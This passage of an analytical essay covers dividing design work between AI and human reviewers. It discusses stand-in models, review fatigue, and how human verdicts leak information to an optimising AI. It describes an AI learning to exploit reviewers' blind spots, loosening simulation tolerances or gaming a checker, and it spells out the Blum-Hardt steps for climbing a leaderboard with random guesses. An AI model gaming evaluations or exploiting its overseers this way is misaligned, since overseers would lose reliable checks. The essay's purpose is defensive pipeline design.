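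Open-source projects show a similar but less consistent pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes written with AI closed without any explicit review. Changes from people with little ownership of the code passed faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI research code across 224 organisations and reports a median gap of 8.1 percentage points between the review rates for AI-assisted and other changes. But the gap disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for most of it.

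The figures on comments are the most useful for checking a firm's claim that people make its human-facing judgments. A firm could truthfully report that people approved every screen and alarm even if most approvals took ten seconds, so an inspector should ask how often reviewers gave reasons and how often they rejected something. The firm can keep those reasons in a record that the AI never receives.

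### From code to finished products

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the extra code reached users. They combined the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, with Microsoft's records of who used AI tools. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, to avoid comparing adopters with people who were also quietly using AI.

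Developers made 180 per cent more commits (small saved changes to the code) with every generation of tools combined. They worked on 50 per cent more projects but published only 30 per cent more releases. The tools' limits explain part of the smaller increase in releases. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the most autonomous agents cannot release software, so the researchers did not estimate their effect on releases. But the gap also appears within a single type of tool. Agents that work alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741 per cent, pull requests by 65 per cent and releases by 20 per cent. New apps became more common in most of the app stores the researchers examined, but total use of new apps did not rise.

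Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to human work later in the process, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of the other; at zero, it cannot. The pump calculation, which adds up days, is equivalent to an elasticity of 0.5. With the software estimate of 0.25 and the same one-third weight on human work, even an infinitely fast AI would raise output to only about 1.4 times its original level, not three times. The comparison is rough because the Demirer model has several stages, but it shows that a ceiling of 3 may be optimistic. One possible reason is that people have more to review when the AI produces more, while the pump calculation holds their work at five days.

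### How physical products differ

Demirer and colleagues caution that their numbers may not apply outside software, and there are reasons to think review could slow the design of a pump either less or more than it slows software. In software, most pull requests are separate changes that somebody wants to include, so twice as many requests mean about twice as much to review. A pump needs only one mechanism, so if the AI returns 200, bench tests and simulations can reject most of them before anyone has to look. The firm can therefore keep the reviewers' workload from growing with the AI's output.

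On the other hand, each human judgment takes longer than in software. A colleague can read a pull request minutes after it arrives, but nurses cannot try a door until someone has built it and the firm has found nurses who are free. Hiring more reviewers shortens a queue but does not make a prototype arrive sooner. Mistakes are also harder to undo. A software company can reverse a bad change the same afternoon, but a pump maker may have to recall devices from hospitals and send the regulator a new submission.

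The software company also kept pace partly by giving review to AI, which a firm with a divided pipeline cannot do for human-facing judgments. Eastwood reports Demirer's advice to look for places where AI can reduce such bottlenecks, including the red tape around approvals. A firm that keeps the division can do this for physical checks and paperwork, but not for the judgments themselves. It could also move resources to the end of the process, as Demirer suggests, although engineers freed from work on gear trains cannot replace nurses in making these judgments.

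### How many designs one person can judge

The field of interactive evolutionary computation has studied what happens when a computer, which doesn't tire, relies on a person's judgments. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2002) surveys this method, in which an algorithm produces candidates and a person's subjective evaluation determines which of them it develops further. Designers have used it for melodies, images, hearing aids and industrial products, where no formula captures what people want.

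Because people tire, researchers usually show them ten to twenty candidates per round, for ten to twenty rounds. Each person therefore makes at most about 400 judgments, often of a picture or a tune that takes a few seconds to judge. Reviewing 200 mechanisms generated in one night would use up half of that limit even if each took as little effort, and judging how a pump feels in the hand takes much more.

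People also judge designs differently as a session goes on. In *Interactive Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization of Software Architectures* (2024), participants spent the most time on the designs in their first round. Later they became better at reading the information on the screen, but less interested in exploring new alternatives. They mildly disagreed that the session took too long, rating that statement 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 8. Reviewers may therefore become faster through skill or boredom, and may not complain of tiredness even as their curiosity fades. Suga, Ogata and Sugano (2008) also found in *Human-Adaptive Robot Interaction Using Interactive EC with Human-Machine Hybrid Evaluation* that people's preferences change easily during the interaction.

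A pump team could check whether reviewers judge consistently throughout a session by showing them an early candidate again near the end without telling them. If many verdicts change, the sessions are too long or the reviewers' standards have shifted, and the team should not compare morning verdicts with afternoon ones.

Pradas-Gómez and colleagues, whose agent prepared jet engine loads, warn that removing mundane tasks can leave engineers with an exhausting supervisory role. Routine work gives people a rest between hard decisions, and they lose that rest if they spend the saved hours making more judgments.

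Researchers have found several ways to make reviewing designs less tiring. In *Reducing User Fatigue in Interactive Genetic Algorithms by Evaluation of Population Subsets*, Quiroz, Louis and colleagues asked users only to pick their favourite from a small sample of a large population, once every several generations. This cut evaluations tenfold compared with a standard method. *Paired Comparisons-based Interactive Differential Evolution* (2009) recommends showing two candidates at a time and describes this as much less tiring than comparing all of them. A knockout among 20 designs takes 19 of these easy comparisons, but it doesn't reliably rank the designs below the winner. Both methods were built to steer an algorithm by a person's taste, but a divided pipeline can use sampling and paired comparisons without telling the AI which design won.

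### Comparing the remedies

Nobody appears to have compared remedies for delay in a divided pipeline. The drawbacks in the table follow from the calculations and the research on fatigue.

| Remedy | How it saves time | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Batches | Several designs share one trial | A flaw common to all of them comes to light late |
| Fewer, more varied candidates | People give fewer verdicts | The best design may not be among those shown |
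| Earlier user tests | Human changes arrive before the AI has done the work | Crude models hide noise, heat and force |
| Looser coupling | Changes on one side reopen less on the other | Fixed limits rule out some good designs |

Testing designs in batches saves time when a trial takes long to set up. Suppose that recruiting nurses and preparing a mock ward takes two days, and testing each design takes half a day. Six separate trials take 15 days, while one trial of all six designs takes five. Waiting for six designs adds little delay because the AI can produce them overnight. But all six come from the same specification, so if it leaves out something that nurses need, the firm will have built six prototypes with the same fault. Testing one design first and the other five together would take seven days and reveal such a fault earlier.

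Showing reviewers fewer candidates reduces errors as well as delay. Suppose reviewers wrongly pass one bad design in ten, and their mistakes are independent. They would pass about 20 of 200 bad designs. With only eight bad designs, the chance of passing at least one would still be 57 per cent, but reviewers would have more time for each design and might make fewer mistakes.

The eight designs should differ in ways people will notice, since the AI's eight best by physical score may be nearly identical. *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (2023) applies quality diversity to interactive design. This family of search methods looks for good solutions of many different kinds instead of a single best one. A pump team could ask for the most accurate mechanism in each combination of light or heavy, quiet or loud, and top or side loading, which gives eight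 designs. Choosing those three features is a human-facing judgment, and the AI needs only the measurements that define them.

Earlier user tests save time only if they prevent more work than they take. Suppose people wait for the AI, and trying out a plastic model beforehand halves the share of physical work that human changes force the AI to redo. With the original shares of 50 and 40 per cent, the total human work falls from 6.25 days to about 5.6, so a two-day round of early tests would lose time. If both shares start at 80 per cent, the human work falls from 13.9 days to 7.4, and the same two days of tests save 6.5 days of work. Even a test that loses time may be worthwhile for safety, because it can reveal a need missing from the specification.

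Looser coupling can save far more when many tasks depend on one another. Eppinger, Whitney and colleagues (1993), in *A Model-Based Method for Organizing Tasks in Product Development*, use the matrix to look for better sequences of tasks. In the pump's eight-task matrix, the accuracy limit, mechanism, battery, alarms and screen formed a loop. Fixing the screen's power budget and the pressure sensor's place early could break most of that loop. Giving every mark among these five tasks a value of 0.5 produces the following totals.

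| Task | Who | Passes with the full loop | Passes after the two decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow accuracy limit | People | 5.5 | 2 |
| Pump mechanism | AI | 9 | 2 |
| Battery | AI | 10 | 1 |
| Alarms | People | 10.5 | 1 |
| Dose-entry screen | People | 9 | 1 |

After the team settles the accuracy limit and the mechanism, it can design the battery, the alarms and the screen once each, in that order.

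The saving depends heavily on the values in the matrix. If every mark is worth 0.25 instead of 0.5, the full loop needs only 1.5 to 1.9 passes of each task, and the two decisions each save less than one pass. Before the team fixes any numbers that users will have to live with, it should therefore ask the people responsible for each task how much they would have to redo.

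## Deciding whether a model may stand in for people

Even with these remedies, engineers still have to wait for people to judge the design. They can avoid most of the wait by using a stand-in, which is a formula, simulation or trained model that replaces the judgment of a person or institution. Crash-test injury limits are a simple stand-in based on a fixed formula. Newer stand-ins estimate how people will respond to each new design, and an AI can run one thousands of times overnight.

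Exoskeleton researchers use models in place of people to predict how hard a body is working. The developers of a floating wind turbine platform used a model meant to predict what a certifier would decide. The two cases lead to different answers about which models can stand in for people when design work is divided between AI and people.

### Tuning an exoskeleton while someone walks

A powered exoskeleton is a motorised frame that applies torque (turning force) to the wearer's joints. Help at the wrong moment in a stride can make walking harder, and the best timing differs between people. In human-in-the-loop optimisation, an algorithm tunes the device while a person walks in it.

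Four numbers define an ankle exoskeleton's torque pattern: the size of the peak, when it comes in the stride, and how long the torque takes to rise and to fall. The wearer walks on a treadmill for two minutes with each pattern while respirometry measures the oxygen and carbon dioxide in their breath. A computer uses these measurements to estimate metabolic rate, the energy the body uses per second. Because breath measurements lag behind the muscles' energy use, the computer fits a curve to the two minutes of data and estimates where the rate would settle. After eight patterns, the algorithm ranks them by energy use, shifts its search towards the best ones and generates eight more.

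Zhang and colleagues used this method in 2017 to tune a laboratory exoskeleton worn on one ankle. It cut wearers' energy use by 24 per cent compared with wearing the device without torque, according to *Comparing optimized exoskeleton assistance of the hip, knee, and ankle* (Franks, Bryan and colleagues, 2021). Franks and colleagues then applied the method to the whole leg, tuning 22 numbers instead of four, and cut energy use by 50 per cent against the same kind of baseline. Their device weighed 13.5 kg, so the gain over ordinary walking must have been smaller.

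The method takes a lot of people's time. Each of the four participants in the whole-leg study completed at least 50 hours of experiments. All four were authors of the paper, because nobody else could spend that long on it.

In the study, the algorithm often made the ankle torque as large and as late in the stride as the rules allowed. When the experiments moved on to several joints at once, participants said these torques were too large to walk in comfortably, so the team lowered the limit from 1 to 0.8 newton metres per kilogram of body mass. Respirometry alone would not have revealed the problem, but asking the wearers can't replace it, because people only notice a change in their energy use when it reaches about 20 per cent.

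Reducing energy use is a physical subproblem because an instrument checks the answer and nobody gives an opinion, even though the test involves a person. Deciding how much torque a wearer should have to tolerate is a human-facing judgment.

### Estimating energy use from the ankle

In *Personalizing exoskeleton assistance while walking in the real world*, Slade, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022) replaced the breath measurements with an estimate from a sensor on the exoskeleton. They already had laboratory data on the ankle movements and breath of ten people walking with about 3,600 patterns of assistance. They used these data to train a simple statistical model that compares two patterns and estimates which one saves more energy.

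The model describes each pattern by a list x of 64 numbers: the ankle's angle at 30 points in the stride, its speed at the same 30 points, and the four numbers that define the torque. With a list of weights w from training, the probability that pattern i is better than pattern j is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−w · (xᵢ − xⱼ)))

The algorithm compares every pair of patterns, adds up each pattern's probabilities and ranks the patterns by their totals. Because every comparison uses the same weights, the ranking depends on a single weighted sum of the 64 numbers, which is simple enough for an engineer to inspect. The model ranks patterns higher when they have larger, later torques and smooth movements that extend the ankle further as the toes leave the ground.

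Testing a pattern now takes 30 seconds of walking instead of two minutes, so 64 patterns take 32 minutes instead of 128. To check the estimate, Slade and colleagues tuned a laboratory exoskeleton for nine people by both methods. The settings agreed to within 5 per cent, and breath measurements showed that they saved similar amounts of energy.

They then built a portable version and tuned it for ten people during an hour of short walks on a public pavement. In a separate outdoor trial with portable respirometry, the participants walked 9 per cent faster than in normal shoes and used 17 per cent less energy over the same distance. Everyone in these experiments had at least eight hours of practice with powered ankle exoskeletons, so beginners might gain less.

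Several participants ended up with the largest torque the portable device could produce. Slade and colleagues suggest that people may feel more stable outdoors and so benefit from more torque. The model may also have led the algorithm to choose more torque. Torque is one of the model's inputs, so the algorithm can improve a pattern's score by raising the torque even if the wearer's movements hardly change. The outdoor trial rules out the possibility that the score improved while the wearer gained nothing, but it does not show that the largest torque was best.

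Slade and colleagues also asked the participants for their opinions, which no estimate of energy use would have predicted. Six of the ten said they would choose the exoskeleton over normal shoes if they walked the course again, and the group was neutral about whether it would be comfortable all day.

### Training on a simulated body

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Experiment-free exoskeleton assistance via learning in simulation*, removed the wearer from the tuning altogether. They trained the controller of a hip exoskeleton on a simulated person 170 cm tall, weighing 72 kg and moved by 208 muscles. The simulation contained three neural networks, which learned together:

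1. One network learned to walk, run and climb stairs by imitating ten seconds of recorded human movement for each activity, all from one person.
2. Another worked out how strongly each muscle had to contract to produce those movements.
3. The controller received the angle and speed of each thigh and learned how to assist the hips.

Luo and colleagues rewarded the controller for reducing the simulated muscles' work while the body stayed balanced and followed the recorded movement. Real people differ from the simulated body, so they randomly varied its muscle strength and the device's mass, friction and sensor delay. Training took just under eight hours on one graphics card.

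They then transferred the controller to a real 3.2 kg exoskeleton without further tuning. Eight able-bodied people did each activity in five-minute trials with the assistance on, with it off, and without the exoskeleton. With the assistance on, average energy use was 24.3 per cent lower for walking, 13.1 per cent lower for running and 15.4 per cent lower for climbing stairs than without the exoskeleton. It fell for every participant, by between 7.6 per cent for one runner and 30.8 per cent for one walker.

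"Experiment-free" describes only the tuning, since the team still trained the controller on recordings of a real person and tested it on real people. The test is convincing partly because it measured metabolic energy, which the controller had not directly optimised. Luo and colleagues had rewarded less simulated muscle work instead, because simulating metabolic energy would have meant calibrating hundreds of muscles. The breath measurements could therefore have shown that this reduction did not save real energy. Two of the researchers share intellectual property in the controller, so a repeat by an unconnected group would be useful.

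The reward also contained a very small model of human judgment. Luo and colleagues penalised sudden changes in the controller's commands as a way to make the assistance more comfortable. Measuring energy use cannot confirm that wearers found it comfortable.

| What guides the tuning | Tuning time for each wearer | People tested | Reduction in energy use | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breath measurements, whole leg | Many hours, within 50 or more hours of experiments | 4 | 50% | Same device without torque |
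| Ankle sensor | 1 hour | 10 | 16% at 1.25 m/s on a treadmill | Normal shoes |
| Simulated body, hip | None | 8 | 24.3% at 1.25 m/s on a treadmill | No exoskeleton |

The table shows that simulation can eliminate tuning time and still produce a large measured benefit, at least for healthy adults. It can't show that simulation is a better guide than an ankle sensor, because the devices assist different joints and different people tested them.

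### Patients

The people who most need an exoskeleton may be the least able to help tune it. Leem, Lee and colleagues (2026) developed the simulation in *Exo-Plore* partly because people with impaired mobility can rarely take part in hours of walking experiments. This is the best argument for a stand-in, since without one these patients may get a device that nobody has tuned for them.

Luo and colleagues' controller does not meet this need yet. They say it cannot be directly applied to people with gait impairments or amputations, because their movements differ too much from those of the simulated body. The controller also switches off its assistance if the wearer's hip movement differs by more than 50 per cent from the recorded range. This is a sensible precaution, but it could leave some patients without help. Hao Su, who directed the project, said in the University of Michigan's *simulation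 training improves performance in robotic exoskeletons* when the results came out that his team was in the early stages of tests with older adults and people with conditions such as cerebral palsy.

In later work, the simulations have advanced faster than the trials. *Musculoskeletal Motion Imitation for Learning Joint-Agnostic Exoskeleton Controllers* (2026) adapts the simulated body to produce assistance for impaired gaits, but the earlier real-world tests it cites involved healthy participants. *Learning Hip Exoskeleton Control Policy via Predictive Neuromusculoskeletal Simulation* (2026) notes that comparatively few studies have put such controllers on physical devices. In *Staged Multi-Agent Training for Human-Exoskeleton Co-Adaptation* (2026), a controller trained in simulation cut energy use in eight healthy adults by 19.7 per cent compared with wearing the device passively, a figure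 that leaves out the effort of carrying it. *Adaptive Control of Lower-Limb Assistive Exoskeleton for Rehabilitation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* leaves tests on a physical device to future work, first with healthy people and then with stroke survivors.

A stroke patient is harder to simulate than a healthy adult. *Pathology-Informed Personalized Exoskeleton Assistance for Post-Stroke Gait Rehabilitation via Simulation-to-Real Reinforcement Learning* explains that gait problems after a stroke vary greatly with the site of the damage, the stage of recovery and the patient's build. Varying muscle strength at random, as Luo and colleagues did, probably cannot reproduce all of this variation.

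Some experiments still put older people and patients in the loop. In *Optimizing exoskeleton assistance to improve walking speed and energy economy*, people aged 65 and over completed four hours of training and tuning. The algorithm adjusted the assistance to lower their metabolic rate and raise the walking speed they chose for themselves. In *Human-in-the-Loop Modeling and Bilateral Skill Transfer Control of Soft Exoskeleton*, ten patients with paralysis on one side of the body walked with a soft exoskeleton. So a developer can't assume that patients are unable to take part. A simulation might supply a reasonable starting point, so that each patient would need only a short session.

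### When nobody measures the result

Slade, Luo and their colleagues all measured people's energy use after the tuning. Mohammadzadeh Gonabadi, Pipinos and colleagues (2025) did not take this step in *Optimizing hip exoskeleton assistance pattern based on machine learning and simulation algorithms*. Using existing data from ten healthy adults who had walked with ten patterns of hip assistance, they trained a model to predict energy use from the peak torque and the time assistance ended. They then used seven algorithms to search for the lowest prediction.

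The lowest simulated result was equivalent, by their estimate, to using 53 per cent less energy than without exoskeleton assistance. They make clear that this is a prediction and not a measurement. In the data behind the model, the best trial was 34.9 per cent below walking with the device switched off. The two baselines may differ, but carrying a switched-off device takes extra effort, so the best trial's saving would probably be smaller against ordinary walking, and further from the prediction.

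The model's reported average error of 0.66 per cent is also probably too low. To get more training data, Mohammadzadeh Gonabadi and colleagues copied each real trial, slightly changing the settings but keeping the energy use the same. They then split the combined data into training and test sets, so near-copies of one trial could end up in both. A model can do well on such a test by reproducing results from its training data, even if it can't predict the effect of new settings.

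Even an accurate model will usually overestimate the setting that it ranks first. Suppose 200 settings are equally good, and the model's error for each is random with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. On average, the model will overestimate the top-ranked setting by about 14 points. Running the same model again would repeat the error, but measuring that setting on a person would reveal it.

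### A floating platform and its automated reviewer

*Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that designs floating platforms for offshore wind turbines. Before construction, a classification society, which certifies ships and offshore structures, reviews the design. Yu and colleagues considered it economically and logistically infeasible to submit every candidate design, so they wrote an "Automated Reviewer" to decide when a design was ready.

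Much of the system resembles the physical half of a divided pipeline. A language model turns the owner's requirements, the sea conditions and the society's rules into a specification. A topology optimiser finds an efficient layout, the system enlarges it for a 20-megawatt turbine, and another optimiser sets the diameter and thickness of the steel tubes. Conventional software simulates the platform in wind and waves. If a simulation fails or a design breaks a physical limit, the system picks from a predefined set of corrections and tries again.

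The reviewer gives each candidate five scores from 0 to 100 and combines them:

S = 0.15 × capacity + 0.30 × steel intensity + 0.25 × unit cost + 0.15 × constructability + 0.15 × fatigue life

Steel intensity is the mass of steel per megawatt. Yu and colleagues calibrated the scoring functions on 11 real floating wind projects of 2 to 20 megawatts. The system stops only when no stage needs repeating, the sizing search has finished without breaking a physical limit, and S is at least 85 with no individual score below 60. A review takes two to five minutes.

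The AI's highest-scoring design, with a score of 91, needed 255.5 tonnes of steel per megawatt. That was 8.1 per cent less than the 278 tonnes needed by TuQiang, a demonstration platform that more than 200 researchers and engineers had developed over two years. The AI design's estimated cost per kilowatt was also 8.1 per cent lower. However, TuQiang was one of the 11 reference projects the AI started from, and TuQiang's chief scientist and the chief engineer of its foundation were among Yu's co-authors.

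The team submitted this one design to the China Classification Society (CCS), whose experts asked three rounds of questions. The first covered the design's overall rationale and stability, the second its strength and fatigue, and the third its moorings and behaviour in extreme conditions. The team answered with further analyses and revised the design. CCS then granted Approval in Principle, which confirms that a concept is feasible and complies with the relevant rules. The platform still needs detailed design, inspection during fabrication and final approval.

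### Does the score predict approval?

The evidence does not support Yu and colleagues' claim that the reviewer's threshold is "a faithful predictor of professional regulatory judgment". They submitted only one design, which CCS approved. By the formula applied to DUCTILE's ten repeat runs, one pass out of one supports 95 per cent confidence only that the true pass rate is at least 5 per cent. They submitted no designs that scored below 85, so nobody knows whether CCS would have approved those too.

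Regulators probably would have approved many of the designs that scored below 85. Yu and colleagues set that threshold at the 90th percentile of reference projects that had already passed independent regulatory review, so about nine in ten of those approved projects scored below it. The threshold may be a good target for an ambitious design, but it does not mark the boundary between approval and rejection.

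This is because steel and cost make up 55 per cent of the score, and they matter far more to the owner than to a body that checks safety. A design with perfect scores for capacity, steel and cost but only 60 for constructability and fatigue life would score 88 and pass. A heavy, expensive platform with 60 for steel and cost and perfect scores for everything else would score 78 and fail, even though a classification society might not object to it.

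Of the subjects CCS asked about, only fatigue has its own score. The system checks stability, strength and moorings through physical simulation and fixed limits before the final score matters, so CCS's approval is better evidence that the simulations are reliable than that the reviewer is.

In one other test, Yu and colleagues rescored the reference projects using rules from DNV, another classification society, and compared the results with the reviewer's scores. The Spearman rank correlation was 0.717, where 1 means the two lists are in the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated. If this comes from 11 projects, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.9, so the true agreement could be weak or very strong. The scores differed by 3.9 points on average.

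Yu and colleagues also report that 89 per cent of projects had both scores above 60 and within 15 points of each other. That percentage is impossible with 11 projects, but it would fit 49 of the 55 separate scores, or eight of nine projects.

The main problem with this comparison is that the same team produced both sets of scores, and produced the second by applying DNV's rules instead of recording what CCS or any other certifier had decided. A larger sample would not solve this. The three DNV documents cover loads, stability and the combined effects of wind and waves, so it is unclear how applying them would produce a score for unit cost.

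A fair test would use past submissions, including rejected ones, that the developers had not seen when they built the model reviewer. The developers would record the model's prediction for each submission, then compare it with the certifier's decision. Because outright rejections may be rare, they could also have the model predict which designs drew the most questions from the certifier.

But a reviewer that passed this test would be a greater problem for a divided pipeline. Yu and colleagues' system keeps searching until a candidate satisfies the reviewer. This is in-loop selection, in which the AI itself optimises against a judgment. If the reviewer did predict what certifiers accept, the certifier's review would no longer be an independent audit. The present reviewer is fairly harmless because it contains so little about regulators. It mostly measures steel, cost and durability, so calling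 it a measure of engineering value would be less confusing.

A better estimate of how much energy an exoskeleton's wearer uses has no such drawback. Even a perfect estimate would only be a better measurement, since no inspector relies on their own judgment to measure someone's oxygen use.

### Conditions for accepting a stand-in

Before accepting a stand-in, a firm should know what it models, whether the AI optimises against it, how often people recheck it and who can change it. The table applies these questions to stand-ins an infusion pump team might want. Its entries are proposals that nobody has tested as a set.

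| Stand-in | What it predicts | May the AI optimise against it? | Recheck | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand strength needed to close the door | Bodies | Yes | Measure nurses using the chosen door | Mechanical lead |
| Comfort rating for the handle | Individual judgment | No | Nurses try every handle that reaches the shortlist | Lead for user trials |
| Rate of dose-entry errors | Individual judgment | No | Nurses try every screen before release | Lead for user trials |
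| Regulator's likely questions | Decisions of an institution | No | Compare with every letter from the regulator | Regulatory lead |

The most important thing about a stand-in is what it models, and its name can be misleading. Yu and colleagues' reviewer sounds like a model of an institution, but it mainly measures physical and economic quantities. A "comfort index" might be a formula for vibration or a neural network trained on thousands of people's ratings. Engineers should therefore check the stand-in's inputs and the data used to set its weights. If those data are people's ratings, choices or decisions, the stand-in models human judgment.

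Luo and colleagues' penalty for sudden changes is a borderline case. It exists because people dislike being jerked about, but its formula contains only the controller's commands. A divided pipeline can accept such a formula in the same way as an injury limit, with people choosing a physical quantity and the AI keeping it low. However, that quantity may be a poor guide to comfort. A network trained on wearers' ratings might be a better guide, but it would also give the AI a detailed model of what wearers approve of.

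Models that stand in for people's bodies can go inside the optimisation, where they save the most time, but models that stand in for people's judgment should stay outside it, and the AI should not receive their scores. People can still use them. The regulatory lead could, for example, use a forecast of the regulator's questions to prepare the file, and the user-trial lead could use predicted error rates to decide which screens to test first. But rejecting every mechanism that scores poorly in a forecast would still be outer-loop selection.

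The drawback of this rule is that a firm gives up the chance to use a good model of nurses' errors in the loop, which could help an AI find a safer screen than any person would design. Supporters of such a model could point to Slade and colleagues, whose estimate worked well inside the loop. But those researchers could check their estimate against breath measurements, which a more attractive design cannot influence. A trial that counts dosing errors comes close to this standard because it records what nurses do, not what they like. The case for an exception is therefore stronger for errors than for comfort. Even so, the AI would be optimising against a model of what nurses notice and overlook, which is the knowledge that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to keep out.

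Designers should recheck a body model against real people whenever it selects a final design, because the top-ranked candidate is the one most likely to have benefited from the model's errors. They should also do so when the users change, such as from healthy adults to patients, or when a design falls outside the range of the original data. Luo and colleagues' controller withdraws its assistance when a wearer's movement differs too much from the recordings. A body model used for design can follow a similar rule and return "no answer" outside its range.

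A recheck with people can be small if the expected effect is large. Slade and colleagues calculated, from the variation in an earlier experiment, that eight participants would give them an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in metabolic rate from 1.64 to 1.44 watts per kilogram. Detecting a fall half that size would take roughly four times as many people. The recheck should also include something the model does not predict, as Slade and colleagues did when they asked participants whether they would choose the exoskeleton over their shoes.

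The AI must not be able to change the stand-in, since lowering a threshold is easier than improving a design. The same applies to the settings of physical checks. Yu and colleagues' system can loosen the numerical tolerance of a simulation that fails to converge and run it again. They limit the system to predefined corrections, log every step, and recommend freezing the tools for regulatory submissions. A firm should also have someone review each loosened tolerance, because a less exact simulation may pass a design that a stricter one would fail.

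People can also weaken a stand-in, particularly when a deadline is close. The person allowed to change it should not be the one whose design has to pass it, and each change should come with a reason and a new check against real people. Franks and colleagues had a good reason to change their torque limit, because wearers had told them it was too high. If they had instead raised a limit because no design could meet it, they would have needed to test the new torque on a wearer before using it in another optimisation.

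## Limiting what human verdicts teach the AI

Even if a firm has people judge every design and uses no stand-in for them, their verdicts can still give its AI a good deal of information about people. When nurses judge a pump, for example, any part of their verdict that reaches the AI is data about nurses. After they had rejected a hundred pump doors, even an optimiser that started with no such data would have a useful record of what these nurses accept. A language model's training data already includes information about people, so the model may need only a few verdicts to identify which of that information applies.

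### Four routes for leakage

Suppose the AI designs the door and tube path of an infusion pump, and six nurses try each prototype. The most obvious way for information about the nurses' judgment to leak to the AI is through revisions within the project. Each time the nurses reject a prototype, the AI changes it and they try again, until one passes. After each round, the AI has another design and verdict to compare with the earlier ones.

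Retraining on accepted designs carries the same information into later projects. A firm may well train its next model on the pumps it has sold, because they look like good examples. Even if the training files contain no verdicts, a model that learns to produce similar pumps also learns something about what nurses accept, because their decisions helped determine which pumps the firm sold.

Written comments reveal more because they give reasons. "The door feels cheap" suggests that nurses judge sturdiness by touch. "Fine, though I didn't look underneath" shows where they would miss a crack.

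Leakage can also happen when the engineers never show the AI a verdict. If they respond to a rejection by changing its settings, objective or training data, run it again, and keep whichever version produces designs that pass, the final system will be fitted to the reviewers' judgments.

This rebuilding is outer-loop selection. Revision, retraining and comments can all produce in-loop selection, because the AI itself adjusts its designs to the feedback it receives. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant think outer-loop pressure is weaker, partly because it acts less often, but they did not measure either kind of pressure.

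### Counting the bits in a verdict

One bit is the information in the answer to a question with two equally likely answers. If a verdict can take m values, k verdicts can form mᵏ different lists, so together they carry at most:

k × log₂(m) bits

A thousand pass-or-fail verdicts therefore carry at most 1,000 bits, and a thousand scores from 0 to 100 carry at most about 6,660. Verdicts carry less information on average if one answer is much more common than the others. If nurses reject 95 per cent of the doors they try, each pass-or-fail verdict carries about 0.29 bits on average.

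Comments are much harder to limit. A 50-word comment from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could carry up to 664 bits. Ordinary English is predictable, so the real figure is far lower, but even a tenth of 664 bits is as much information as 66 pass-or-fail verdicts can carry. A comment can also reveal directly what a nurse noticed, which the AI could otherwise learn only by comparing many designs.

Removing the verdicts from a set of accepted designs does very little to limit what an AI can learn about those verdicts. If a firm trains a new model on the 50 designs that nurses accepted out of 1,000, the choice of those 50 carries about 282 bits of information, about the same as a full list of the 1,000 verdicts.

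Rebuilding the system leaks less information about people to the AI if the engineers only choose between ready-made versions. Picking one of 32 versions based on the nurses' verdicts adds at most 5 bits. This limit no longer applies if the engineers rewrite the objective after watching the nurses, because they can put anything they have learned into it.

The bit count must also include anything else that varies with the verdict. If a verdict can arrive in any of eight working hours, depending on how long the nurses argued, its timing can add at most 3 bits. The engineers can prevent this by returning every verdict at a fixed time.

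### Why a few bits can still do harm

A limit on information does not itself limit damage, but Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proved a rule that connects the two in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. Suppose a bad outcome has a probability of at most β for any answers fixed in advance. If the answers depend on the data and carry at most b bits, the probability is at most 2ᵇ × β.

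For the pump, the bad outcome might be a door with a flaw that these particular nurses overlook. If its probability starts at one in a million, ten pass-or-fail verdicts could raise it to about one in a thousand. After 20 verdicts the formula gives a limit above 100 per cent, so it offers no protection. This is the worst case, and an AI would rarely use every bit so well, but the rule still gives no guarantee to a firm that limits its verdicts to 1,000 bits.

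The harm also depends on what the AI already knows. Suppose a language model has learned from old inspection reports that inspectors fall into eight types, one of which never opens the casing. Three yes-or-no answers could then identify an inspector's type. The calculation includes those three bits but leaves out what the model already knew about that type, which it can now use.

### How random guesses can climb a leaderboard

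Machine learning researchers face a similar problem when they test many versions of a model on the same data. They hold back a test set, whose correct answers (labels) the model has not seen, to estimate how well it will do on new cases. The first estimate is fair, but Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) points out that once a team changes its model in response to a score, the model depends on the test data. Later scores may then improve even though the model does no better on new cases.

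Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed how far this can go. They studied competitions of the kind hosted by Kaggle, a website where teams predict hidden labels and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Kaggle calculates those scores from some of the labels and keeps the rest for the final ranking. In Blum and Hardt's attack, a participant with two possible answers for each case does the following:

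1. Submit k lists of random guesses.
2. Keep every list that scores at least 50 per cent.
3. For each case, choose the answer that most of the kept lists give.

Each kept list is, by luck, slightly better than chance on the public labels, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. With k submissions and n public labels, the combined list beats 50 per cent by an amount that grows at least in proportion to √(k/n), so quadrupling the submissions roughly doubles the false improvement. By a rough calculation, a participant who has learned nothing about the task would reach an apparent accuracy of 57 per cent with 400 submissions against 4,000 labels, and 61 per cent with 1,000 submissions.

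Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the leaderboard score. Averaged over five runs, that score kept improving as submissions increased, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed close to chance. Modest rounding does not stop the attack, which works as long as the scores are accurate to within 1/√n, where n is the number of leaderboard labels, or about 1.6 percentage points here. Replacing scores with pass or fail would not have helped either, because the participant needs only one bit per submission, which is whether the list reached 50 per cent.

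Finely graded scores can reveal even more. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) describes an attack that used the scores of a cervical cancer screening contest to achieve a perfect result and a rank of fourth out of 848 on the first-stage leaderboard.

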